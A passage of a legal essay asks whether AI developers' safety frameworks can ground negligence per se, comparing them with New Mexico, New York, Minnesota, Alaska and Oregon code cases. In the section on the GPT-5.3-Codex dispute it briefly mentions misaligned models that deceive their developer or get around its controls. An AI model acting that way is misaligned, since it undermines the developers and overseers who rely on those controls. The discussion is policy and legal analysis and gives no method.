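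A court could read such a clause in two ways. If it requires safeguards that are actually sufficient, the jury has to decide what was sufficient, which is much the same question as in ordinary negligence. If it requires only that the named official find them sufficient, the jury only has to decide whether the official did so, but the developer complies even if the official's decision was poor. Neither reading gives a plaintiff a definite safety standard. A plaintiff has the best chance against a developer that skipped the procedure altogether. For example, OpenAI's framework commits it to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and a plaintiff could easily prove that the document was missing.

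Outside assessments have found similar gaps in the thresholds. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, classed the thresholds in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy as qualitative and noted that the company had not explained how it chose them. Anthropic kept a list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that concerned it, but shared the list only with selected organisations. A jury would need that list to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The institute's companion assessment, *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), found that some of xAI's mitigations did not correspond to the company's own threshold. It found no public safety framework for three other companies.

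These assessments evaluate whether a framework is a good safety plan, not whether a jury could apply it. A plan full of definite but trivial duties would satisfy the specificity requirement without protecting anyone.

### The duty to halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the strongest clause in any of these documents. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Halting is a definite act, but OpenAI decides when the duty begins and writes the standard for ending it.

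After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the model responsible had apparently already met the Critical criteria. The head of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, agreed that this was the "plain reading".

The next case concerned a different model, Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one type of training on models intended for release. The largest planned training run was on hold, and many Astra workloads had stopped until they could meet stricter security rules, though some Astra training already met the rules and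 continued. OpenAI declared the model Critical on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), and according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model two days later with stronger protections.

OpenAI halted much of its further development, but not all of it. The company could argue that the duty to halt began only when it made the formal finding on September 1, and that by then it had specified the necessary safeguards. A critic could reply that a duty to stop is worth little if it begins only after the developer has finished investigating. A jury would have to decide when Astra became Critical and what a Critical standard of safeguards was, which the 2025 framework did not define. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but did not promise to. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*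 reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training.

The legal framework's highest tier for cyberattacks uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but it imposes no express duty to halt. The developer may continue if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

### How the promises have changed

Anthropic's early experience shows why a developer might prefer flexible wording. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls, including a set of evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline. On its page of policy revisions, Anthropic (2026) maintains that the delay improved the evaluations and that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk. It concluded that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies" and extended the deadline to six months. The same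 revision replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, because specific methods had gone out of date.

If a sensible three-day delay counted as negligence per se, developers would have even more reason to avoid deadlines.

The 2025 revisions were narrower. On March 31 Anthropic added a threshold for weapons development and dropped a commitment, which it now considered unnecessarily complex, to define the evaluations for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14 it excluded all sophisticated insiders, not just those working for a state, from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. It reasoned that the dangers addressed by that standard did not depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it.

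Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had undertaken to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time. Version 3.0 made a large change on February 24, 2026, by removing that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

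Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It replaced the old commitment with published safety goals, regular risk reports, and outside review of some of those reports. Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

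The old pledge might not have satisfied the specificity requirement either, since it depended on whether mitigations were adequate. But its removal shows how far a developer can go in changing its own framework. Two months before removing it, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Anthropic removed the pledge openly, from a document it classes as voluntary, but the statute would have allowed the same change to a binding document.

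Some of the remaining commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its rivals with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, delaying development if necessary. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

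OpenAI's version instead allows its requirements to fall. A clause on "marginal risk" in the 2025 Preparedness Framework says OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk to the world regardless of what OpenAI does, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

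Under clauses like these, a jury would have to examine another company's models and safeguards to decide what care the defendant owed. The clauses also let the required level of care change without any amendment to the framework's text, so a statute's rules on publishing and justifying modifications might never apply. OpenAI's legal framework contains no such clause.

The April 2025 revision made other changes to OpenAI's voluntary framework:

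- It removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, on the ground that this risk did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
- It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, partly because OpenAI could not study them fully outside a classified setting.
- It gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous adversarial testing.
- It made AI self-improvement a tracked risk in its own right.

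In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. The document lists examples of suitable safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI warns against treating the list as a definitive checklist.

Even the developers' numerical thresholds have not had fixed meanings. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that its wording could also refer to doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to achieve. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. A footnote gives the example that if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, a model's effective scale grows ninefold, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold. But Anthropic must also find it plausible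 that automation is substantially responsible for the increase. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude a case in which AI merely stops progress from slowing down, and admitted that the concept had "proven difficult to operationalize".

By then Anthropic had issued five versions of the policy in under five months. A plaintiff would first have to identify the version in force on the day of the breach. That is fairly easy with Anthropic's voluntary policy, because the company publishes each version by its effective date and the board must approve every change. OpenAI's legal framework allows the full 30 days to publish a material update. The company's legal staff oversee changes, and material ones go to a board committee "for oversight", which may not mean approval. OpenAI could therefore adopt a change before announcing it.

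### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released it without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required for a model with that rating. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

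The disputed clause is in a table. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes the instruction "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving it. The neighbouring column, which describes the risks, includes a warning that a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could undermine all of OpenAI's other protections. But that warning begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range Autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

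The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column, in which a High rating is enough to require the extra safeguards. OpenAI read the columns together and said in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and described the report as a clarification. Calvin, of Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

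OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text, because it makes sense to match a safeguard to the risk described beside it. But an appendix to the framework counts against that reading. It lists lack of autonomy as one of the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. That suggests the requirement applies to every model with a High rating, and that a developer can meet it by proving that the model is not autonomous. If lack of autonomy already removed the requirement, OpenAI would have little need to list it as a way to meet the requirement.

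The difference matters because OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment. If autonomy triggers the duty, a critic has to show that the model had it, whereas OpenAI has to show that the model lacked it if lack of autonomy is a way to meet the duty. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show this, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

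California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no official ruling on the claim by early December 2026. The Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, counts the episode as an evasion of the rules and complains that the companies write the standards they are judged by.

If a court had to decide what the framework meant, a reasonable outside reader's understanding would be a better guide than OpenAI's later explanation, because SB 53 requires publication so that outsiders can see what a developer has undertaken to do. OpenAI could argue that it knows best what it meant. But if a developer's later explanation controlled, the developer could change its duty after the fact, call the change a clarification, and escape the statutory duty to publish and justify a material modification. Contract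 law offers some support for the outside reader's view, since courts often resolve an ambiguity against the party that drafted the text. The argument is weaker when the state seeks a penalty, because courts hesitate to punish someone on a doubtful reading. That concern has less force in a negligence suit, which seeks compensation.

An ambiguous clause can still set a definite standard. This one leaves two possible rules for when the safeguards are due, and judges regularly choose between competing readings of a statute. OpenAI could hardly rely on the excuse that a requirement was presented to the public in a confusing way, because it wrote the text and could have corrected it before the release.

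Even if a court ruled for the Midas Project, the clause would have other weaknesses. It applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so someone injured by a customer's use of the model might not have suffered the type of harm it was meant to prevent. The framework also does not define "large-scale". The "High standard" requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a jury would have to decide how much protection was enough. If OpenAI had used no safeguards against misalignment, the breach would be obvious on the stricter reading. But under *Perry*, even an obvious breach may not be enough for negligence per se if the same wording would require difficult judgments in other cases.

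## Guardrails and construction sites: how courts test a rule for definiteness

Building codes and construction regulations mix definite and vague wording, much as the developers' frameworks do. A code may set the width of a gap in one chapter and condemn anything "dangerous to life" in another. The highest courts of New Mexico and New York have had to separate the definite requirements from the vague ones, sometimes within a single sentence.

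### A gap in a balcony railing

On July 28, 2001, Melanie Heath was standing with her three-year-old son, Holdyn, on the second-storey balcony outside her apartment in Las Cruces, New Mexico. When she went inside to answer the telephone, he fell through an eight-and-three-quarter-inch gap between a wooden column and the first post of the guardrail, and landed head first on the pavement. He fractured his skull and allegedly developed epilepsy.

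The apartments were built in 1982, when the city applied the 1979 edition of the Uniform Building Code, which it had adopted by ordinance. That edition allowed up to nine inches between posts. Later editions cut the maximum to six inches and then to four because children were falling through such gaps or getting stuck in them. The four-inch limit was in force when Holdyn fell.

Heath sued the owner, Gerald Deabel, who had bought the building in 1994. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider negligence per se, and the jurors found that Deabel had not been negligent under the ordinary rule. The gap was more than twice as wide as the four inches the current code allowed, so if that limit had applied to the balcony, the jurors would have had to find a breach unless Deabel had an excuse.

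The source of the rule did not weaken Heath's case, as it might have in New York or Ohio. New Mexico's current model instruction on negligence per se, the state Supreme Court's *UJI 13-1501 NMRA* (2025), covers statutes, and it has a companion for ordinances. Judges may adapt it for regulations. The only dispute was whether the code set a definite standard for this railing.

Justice Bosson (2008), in *Heath v. La Mariana Apartments*, agreed that the four-inch rule was definite enough for a new building. The harder question was whether the code also required owners of older buildings to narrow the gaps in their guardrails. Heath relied on two general clauses. Under one, any building "dangerous to human life" was a public nuisance that the owner had to repair, demolish or remove. The other allowed an existing building to stay in use as long as that use was "not dangerous to life". She argued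 that a wide gap on an upper floor endangers a small child's life, so the owner must remove the danger by meeting the current limit.

Bosson rejected the argument because nothing in the code connected Heath's clauses to the guardrail rule. Neither clause mentioned the guardrail section or even the chapter that contained it. A definite standard, he wrote, "cannot be manufactured simply by selecting several unrelated provisions" from a complex code. The provisions have to be related within the code's structure in a way that shows the enacting body meant to set a standard more specific than ordinary care.

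One of them did refer to an appendix on existing buildings, but the appendix hurt her case. It listed the features that owners had to alter, including exits, basement access, sprinklers and smoke detectors, but not guardrails. Bosson inferred that the drafters had not meant to make owners update guardrails.

He added that if the appendix had mentioned guardrail spacing, the court could probably have read "dangerous to life" as adopting the current limit for old buildings too. Heath would then have been entitled to her instruction, but the verdict might not have changed. Bosson also noted evidence that Heath had been negligent herself and that the gap had caused only some of her son's injuries, or perhaps none.

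### Vague words other than "reasonable"

Without a link to the guardrail rule, Heath could rely only on the phrase "dangerous to life". Bosson conceded that the phrase differs in meaning from "ordinary care", but concluded that it added "little if anything" to the ordinary duty. He reasoned that jurors would have to weigh all the circumstances to apply it, and that a reasonable owner would usually fix a life-threatening condition anyway.

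This is the most debatable step in the opinion, because the two standards can give different answers. A railing with a hidden defect that no inspection would reveal is dangerous to life even if its owner has been careful. Bosson claimed only that such cases are unusual, and he left an owner's ignorance of a defect to the law of excuses. He decided the point based on the work the jurors would have to do, so a rule can fail the test without containing the word "reasonable" or a synonym. The same reasoning would count against OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

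The court also disavowed two earlier New Mexico decisions. In 2003 it had allowed negligence per se under a law against following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", and in 1989 the state's Court of Appeals had allowed it under a law against "negligently" letting livestock wander onto a fenced highway. Both laws would fail the new test because they left the jury to decide whether the defendant had been careful. Some traffic laws therefore cannot support negligence per se, even though traffic laws inspired the doctrine.

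The decision also helps plaintiffs on another point. The Court of Appeals had worried that a duty to retrofit would conflict with a landlord's ordinary duty to keep common areas reasonably safe. Bosson saw no difficulty, because a definite rule may demand more than ordinary care, in which case it adds to the common law. Under this reasoning, a developer could not escape negligence per se merely by showing that its framework was stricter than the practice of other careful companies.

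### A vague clause with definite neighbours

The test in *Heath* came from a case about a power line. In October 1992, a builder named Jose Abeita was putting up a garage beside a mobile home in Dulce, New Mexico. The homeowner had chosen a spot directly under an electric cooperative's line. Employees of the cooperative noticed the work, warned the homeowners and arranged to move the line, but did not turn off the power. On October 28, Abeita was sweeping the new roof when the metal handle of his broom touched the line, and the shock killed him.

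The trial judge read the jury five clauses from the state's electrical regulations and told them that violating any one was negligence as a matter of law. Three set minimum heights for different kinds of lines. A line of this kind had to be at least eight feet above any building it crossed, and the wire was about five feet four inches above Abeita's roof. The other two were general. One required the utility to reduce hazards to life "so far as practicable", and the other called for "adequate clearance" from places people could reach.

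The jury found the cooperative 60 percent at fault, and the cooperative objected on appeal to the two general clauses. In *Abeita v. Northern Rio Arriba Elec. Coop*, Judge Hartz (1997) thought the first might well be improper. If "practicable" just meant "reasonable", the clause added nothing to the cooperative's existing duty to act reasonably. But for the same reason it had done no harm, and the verdict could stand.

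Hartz also doubted that "adequate clearance" was definite enough by itself. But the jurors had the minimum heights in front of them, and the trial judge could conclude that those figures explained what "adequate" meant. The cooperative's own lawyer had practically admitted this at trial, saying that the later clauses "come in and tell you what those clearances are".

That concession makes *Abeita* a rather weak precedent for the idea that a definite clause can cure a vague one. Bosson, who had sat on the *Abeita* panel, still treated that idea as a general rule in *Heath*, and the state's highest court adopted it.

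The rule matters most where the definite clause does not cover the defendant by itself. Abeita's family could have relied on the eight-foot minimum alone. Heath could not rely on the four-inch limit alone because it applied only to new construction. She needed the general clause to extend the limit to an old building, and a general clause can do that only if the text connects the two clauses.

A link of this kind could make many vague phrases in frameworks definite. "Appropriate safety mitigations," for example, would become definite if the same document stated which mitigations are appropriate at each level of risk. A list of examples, like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, would probably not be enough, because a jury could not infer a breach just because one of them was missing.

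### Which edition governs an old building

The Uniform Building Code also generally required owners of older structures to maintain safeguards "in conformance with the code edition under which installed." Deabel's railing therefore had to meet the 1979 edition for as long as it stood, and its gap was a quarter of an inch under that edition's limit. The exceptions were the features listed in the appendix, such as exits and smoke detectors, which owners presumably had to update with each new edition.

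A child living in the building in 2001 therefore had only the protection that the code's drafters had twice decided was inadequate. The nine-inch rule was definite but out of date, and negligence per se offers no remedy for an outdated rule. An injured tenant has to rely on ordinary negligence and argue that a careful owner would have narrowed the gap without being ordered to.

AI developers will face the same problem whenever they revise a framework. A model released under one version may still be in use after the company has adopted two more, and the framework statutes do not specify which version governs it. *Heath* suggests that a court would not infer a duty to add new safeguards to an old model from general language about managing catastrophic risk. The framework would have to impose that duty expressly, as the building code did for smoke detectors. The practical case for exempting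 old models is weaker than the case for exempting old balconies, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can often add a safeguard without rebuilding anything. But Bosson decided the case on the code's wording and did not rely on the cost of retrofitting.

Taken literally, the code's rule also protected people by holding an old railing to its original standard even if a later edition was more lenient. The framework statutes have no equivalent rule, so a developer that weakens its framework could presumably relax the safeguards on models it has already released, unless the framework itself forbids it.

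### New York's construction rules

New York's highest court has worked on a similar problem since 1993 under section 241(6) of the state's Labor Law, which protects construction workers. The section's first sentence requires construction sites to provide "reasonable and adequate protection and safety". Its second sentence lets the state's labor commissioner make rules, which form part of the Industrial Code, and requires owners and contractors to comply with them.

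Section 241(6) gives injured workers a statutory claim separate from negligence per se, and mainly widens the group of people who may have to pay. An owner who never supervised the work can be liable because someone else on the site broke a rule. But Judge Garcia (2022) noted in *Toussaint v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J* that the breach is "merely some evidence of negligence", and that the owner can still argue that the worker was partly to blame. Lawyers sometimes blur the difference. Bexis, for example, lists a section 241(6) decision, *Morris v. Pavarini Construction*, among the authorities on negligence per se.

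The requirement of a definite rule comes from the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Ross v. Curtis-Palmer Hydro-Electric Co.* (1993). Charles Ross, a welder, had to join a seam near the top of a shaft 40 to 50 feet deep. To reach it, he sat at the edge of a temporary platform with one leg stretched out and leaned down into the shaft. He had asked for a ladder, but his supervisor said there was no time. After about two and a half hours he could not straighten his back, and he remained disabled despite surgery.

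His claim under section 241(6) failed because the rules he relied on were too general. The court held that a rule must contain a "specific, positive command". Words such as "adequate", "effective", "proper", "safe" and "suitable" only restate the ordinary duty of care.

The court's reason was specific to construction law. Another section of the Labor Law makes an owner liable for an unsafe workplace only if the owner had some control over the work. That limit would be almost meaningless if a worker could sue an owner who had no control by citing a rule that equipment must be "safe".

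### One sentence, two results

In *Morris*, the court applied this test to the parts of a single sentence. Glenford Morris, a carpenter, was working on a new building in Manhattan when a large object fell on his hand. He said it was a form, a mold that builders fill with concrete to make a wall. The Industrial Code required forms to be "structurally safe" and "properly braced or tied together so as to maintain position and shape".

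Judge Smith (2007), in *Morris v. Pavarini Construction*, held that "structurally safe" and "properly" were too vague to support the claim, but that the rest of the second requirement, that forms be "braced or tied together", was definite enough. He set the vague words aside and asked whether the remaining words still required someone to do something.

Morris had not yet won. The object that hit him was only one side of an unfinished form, and the owner and construction manager argued that the rule applied only to completed forms. Smith sent the case back for evidence from people who knew how builders assemble concrete walls.

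Of the three experts who testified, an engineer called by the defendants admitted that builders can brace the first side of a form when they raise it, and that this side may stand for days before they finish the form. The witnesses agreed that an unbraced wall could blow over. On the second appeal, Judge Rivera (2014), in *Morris v Pavarini Constr*, concluded that the rule could sensibly apply to one side of a form and upheld the judgment Morris had won without a trial. Judge Pigott, the only dissenter, thought that "forms" meant finished forms and that the rule was meant to keep them stable before and during the pouring of concrete.

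Under the second *Morris* decision, a clause can be definite about what someone must do even if it is unclear when the duty applies. Judges can resolve that uncertainty by interpretation, with help from experts if the terms are technical. The dispute over when GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards was of this kind.

*Misicki v. Caradonna* (2009) applied the same approach to the claim of Igor Misicki, a laborer hurt on a project at a New York apartment complex. The rule he cited had three relevant sentences. The first required owners and contractors to keep power-operated equipment "in good repair and in proper operating condition", and the second required "sufficient inspections of adequate frequency". The third required them, on discovering any defect or unsafe condition, to correct it by "necessary repairs or replacement". Judge Read, writing for a four-to-three majority, allowed the claim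 to proceed on the third sentence only.

As a result, plaintiffs must choose the right sentence to rely on. Later that year, a worker in *Morgan v. Jacobs* (N.Y. App. Div. 2009) relied on the words "proper operating condition" in the same regulation and lost. In 2010 the state's highest court dismissed a similar claim in *Gasques v State of New York*, based on a rule that required machinery to be "in good repair and in safe working condition."

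### Where the New York test becomes unpredictable

In *Toussaint*, a worker at the World Trade Center site was driving a power buggy, a small vehicle for moving materials, when he lost control and crushed Curby Toussaint against a machine for bending steel rods. The Industrial Code allowed only "a trained and competent operator designated by the employer" to drive a power buggy. The driver was neither trained nor designated, which clearly violated the rule.

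Judge Garcia and three other judges still held that the rule was too general. They applied the principle that a court must examine the text "without reference to the underlying facts", so even a flagrant breach does not help a plaintiff if the words are vague. The Texas court reasoned the same way in *Perry*. Judge Wilson, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that the common law might require a driver to be competent but does not require an employer to train and formally designate one.

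The court divided four to three again in May 2026, in *Mann v. Mezuyon, LLC*. William Mann was repairing a drilling rig at a Manhattan excavation when the back of an excavator swung round and struck him. A rule forbade letting people work in any area where excavation equipment might strike or endanger them. Judge Troutman wrote for the majority that a rule must both identify a specific hazard and require a specific action to deal with it. This rule did not meet that test because it did not require any protective measure or set a minimum distance from the machines.

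Wilson, by now the chief judge, thought the rule's order to keep people away was quite definite. The common law would let workers stand near an excavator if the site took reasonable precautions, but the rule excluded them whatever the precautions. Read literally, the rule would also have excluded the excavator's own crew. He avoided that result by relying on a neighbouring rule that let the crew stand within the machine's range.

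Troutman refused to combine the two rules. She wrote that a more concrete section of the code cannot turn a general one into a definite command, and she called the attempt "alchemy". New York is stricter here than New Mexico, because a clause under section 241(6) has to qualify by itself. Bosson would have allowed a general clause to borrow a definite standard if the text had connected them.

The results of these cases are hard to reconcile:

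| What the rule required | Definite enough? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forms must be "structurally safe" | No | *Morris* (2007) |
| Forms must be "braced or tied together so as to maintain position and shape" | Yes | *Morris* (2007) |
| Remove, sand or cover anything that makes a floor slippery | Yes | *Rizzuto* (1998) |
| Keep equipment "in proper operating condition" | No | *Misicki* (2009) |
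| Correct defects on discovery by "necessary repairs or replacement" | Yes | *Misicki* (2009) |
| Only a "trained and competent" person whom the employer has designated may drive a power buggy | No | *Toussaint* (2022) |
| Keep people out of areas where excavation equipment might strike or endanger them | No | *Mann* (2026) |

Everyone agrees that a rule merely requiring safe equipment is too indefinite. But a careful employer would clean a slippery floor and repair a broken machine without being required to, so it is hard to see why rules requiring those things add more to ordinary care than a rule about who may drive a vehicle. The lower appeal courts had disagreed about the excavator rule before *Mann*. Wilson complained that the test had produced "chaos" and that judges now needed "sticky notes from the Legislature" marking the rules that count.

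*Mann* makes it harder to rely on a promise to avoid a danger if the promise doesn't specify how. Anthropic's former pledge on models capable of catastrophic harm has the same structure as the excavator rule, because it forbids a dangerous situation but leaves the company to work out where the danger begins and what would remove it.

### What the construction cases are worth

The New York decisions are useful because the court compares each clause with the ordinary duty of care, as courts do in negligence per se. They are also more detailed than most negligence per se opinions, in which courts often quote a vague phrase and reject it without considering whether the rest of the sentence is definite enough to apply.

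There are good reasons not to copy their results, though. The New York court is deciding when to hold an owner who may have done nothing wrong liable for someone else's carelessness, which gives it an incentive to demand very precise rules. A developer that breaks its own framework is answering for its own conduct, so a clause that fails under section 241(6) might still be definite enough for negligence per se. A clause that passes in New York might also not be definite enough for negligence per se. Violating it gives the worker only evidence of negligence, so the court has never had to decide whether the clause is precise enough to take the question of negligence away from the jury.

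Section 241(6) raises another difficulty for a plaintiff relying on the RAISE Act. In New York, breaking a statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence per se, but breaking an administrative rule is only evidence of negligence. Section 241(6) is a statute that requires owners to comply with the commissioner's rules, but this requirement does not give the rules the force of a statute, so breaking them is still only evidence of negligence.

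As Wilson recounted in his *Toussaint* dissent, the legislature removed all of section 241's detailed safety requirements in 1962 and left a provision for the commissioner to make rules. The Court of Appeals later explained that, because the statute no longer contained "any specific directions", a violation of the rules could be only evidence of negligence. The legislature restored the detailed requirements in 1969, and a violation of them once again led to liability without further proof of fault.

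The RAISE Act's framework duty looks much more like the 1962 version, because the precautions are in another document. A developer can argue that if a statute's order to comply could not raise a public official's safety rules to the level of a statute, it should not raise a private company's rules to that level either. A plaintiff could respond that the Labor Law cases concern agency rules, and that the RAISE Act separately allows a penalty for breaking the framework. That response is reasonable, but New York's highest court would have to accept a distinction it has not yet drawn.

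California's presumption of negligence covers regulations and ordinances as well as statutes, so a plaintiff there would not face this obstacle, but the clause would still have to be definite.

### Testing a clause in a framework

Suppose a framework contains this sentence: "Before release, we will evaluate each model appropriately, including by running our standard intrusion test, and will apply adequate safeguards." A developer would argue that "appropriately" and "adequate" make the whole promise vague. Under the approach in *Morris*, a court would set those words aside and look at what is left. The promise to run the intrusion test would remain, but the promise of safeguards would have no content, because it specifies no measure that the company must take.

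The next step is to look for text that fills the gaps. If the framework elsewhere requires a particular safeguard for any model that passes a certain score, and links that requirement to the phrase "adequate safeguards", a New Mexico court could read the two together. If the requirement appears in an unrelated chapter, or in a different document that the framework never mentions, the plaintiff could not combine them under *Heath*. A New York court following *Mann* might refuse to combine them even with the link. The plaintiff would then have to rely directly on the clause that requires the safeguard.

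A judge might then have to decide what the surviving promise covers. "Release" could include a preview for a few customers, and "standard intrusion test" could mean the version in use when the company wrote the framework or the one its engineers use now. These are questions of meaning, and expert witnesses could help the judge answer them, as they did with the concrete forms.

After that, the jury should have to decide only whether the company ran the test before release, not how much testing a careful developer would have done.

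## Electrical codes written by private bodies and adopted as law

Even a clause that passes this test has a private author, as did the building code in *Heath*, which an association of building officials wrote. Much of American safety law began the same way. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code. According to *The National Electrical Code (NEC)*, a guide from the electrical safety foundation ESFI, 19 expert panels revise the code every three years, and any member of the public may propose a change. The code is not law by itself, but state and local governments commonly adopt it.

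Courts regularly apply negligence per se to incorporated private standards, which are private codes that a government has made law. Private authorship alone would therefore not protect an AI developer that broke its own framework. The developer's better argument concerns how the text became law.

### Private codes that courts have enforced

On February 26, 1987, a fire started in the boiler room under Duane Roberts's drugstore in Brainerd, Minnesota, and spread through the neighbouring property. The Uniform Fire Code required a fire door in the boiler room. The local fire chief had cited Roberts in 1984 for not having one, but Roberts never installed one. When the neighbours sued, the trial judge told the jurors that a breach of the code was only one piece of evidence to consider, and they found that Roberts had not been negligent.

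In *Alderman's Inc. v. Shanks* (1995), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the missing door was negligence per se and ordered a new trial on whether it had caused the damage. The court treated the code as a state regulation and did not discuss its private origin. It explained in a footnote that a 1974 statute had authorised a state agency to adopt a fire code. The state fire marshal adopted the 1973 edition in 1975, then replaced it in 1983 with the 1982 edition and some state amendments.

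A public official had also decided how the code applied to this building. The drugstore lacked the basement sprinklers, the fire stops around pipes and the fire-resistant boiler room ceiling that the code required. But the building was older than the code, which let existing conditions continue unless the fire chief considered them a distinct hazard. The chief had inspected the building without citing these three conditions, so the court excused them. An appendix required sprinklers and fire stops even in old buildings, but its purpose was to protect people, and this fire had damaged only property. Roberts was therefore negligent per se only for breaking a rule that the marshal had adopted and the chief had ordered Roberts to obey.

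The Minnesota Supreme Court later limited the doctrine for landlords, holding in *Bills v. Willow Run I Apartments* that a landlord is not negligent per se if it had no notice of a building-code violation and no opportunity to fix it.

Alaska's courts have enforced an engineering society's code in the same way. In July 1977 Charles Harned, a mechanic, was filling a portable air tank when it exploded and severed his left arm at the elbow. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for such tanks required a drain at the lowest practicable point of any tank subject to corrosion, and this tank had none. Harned argued that water had collected inside and corroded the steel until it burst. The trial judge told the jury that a breach of the code was "mere evidence" of negligence, and the jury found for Dura, the company that had taken over the manufacturer.

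The Alaska Supreme Court reversed in *Harned v. Dura Corporation* (1983). Alaska had adopted the code, which the court described as "extremely precise and nationally recognized", so violating it was negligence per se. At the second trial, the judge ruled that Dura was negligent per se because of four violations, including using steel that was too thin and failing to test the tank with water under pressure. The jury awarded Harned $2,161,000, and the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the award in *Dura Corp. v. Harned* (1985). The award can't be attributed to the changed instruction alone, because the second judge also ruled that the tank was a defective product, which was a separate ground of liability.

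The electrical code has had the same effect. The 1985 opinion describes an earlier Alaska case, *Osborne v. Russell*, in which an electrician switched off a circuit instead of insulating its exposed wires. Someone switched it back on, and the wires electrocuted another worker. The electrician was negligent per se because he had not followed the National Electrical Code. North Carolina's Court of Appeals ruled similarly in *Frederick R. Jenkins v. Starrett Corporation*, a case about the grounding of a service station's ice machine. A state council had adopted the code, which gave it the force of law.

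### What a code is worth without adoption

*Harned* also shows that negligence per se can depend on whether a state had adopted the private code. The manufacturer made the tank in South Dakota in the early 1960s, but South Dakota did not adopt the engineers' code until 1974. Dura conceded on appeal that Alaska law applied. The Alaska Supreme Court noted that if Dura withdrew that concession and South Dakota law governed, the judge would not necessarily have to instruct the jury on negligence per se.

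The code would still have counted as evidence. The court criticised the trial judge for telling the jurors when South Dakota had adopted the code, because they might have concluded that Dura had no obligation to follow it. That would have undermined the instruction that let them weigh the breach as evidence. The same missing drain could therefore prove a lack of care in one state but only be evidence of it in another.

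New York's courts also admit private standards as "some evidence of negligence", according to an article from Primerus, a network of law firms. The article's example is the standards of the American National Standards Institute, a private body that approves technical codes. Given how New York treats ordinances and agency rules, a city's or agency's adoption of a private code would help a plaintiff less in New York than in Alaska.

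### The void codes in *Hillman*

An adoption can also fail. Les Hillman lost an $82,500 verdict because Oregon had adopted two electrical codes in the wrong way.

Hillman ran a paint shop in The Dalles, Oregon, and occasionally took jobs that involved climbing. On December 21, 1952, he was removing two beams from the wall of a burned-out building. The local public utility had put up a transformer platform in the alley beside it, and one of the platform's fittings stood about 14 inches from the wall. The top of the fitting had no insulation, and the installation carried about 12,470 volts. Hillman was leaning over the wall, trying to push a 120-pound steel plate off it, when his right heel apparently touched the fitting. The shock knocked him off the wall, and he was badly hurt in the fall.

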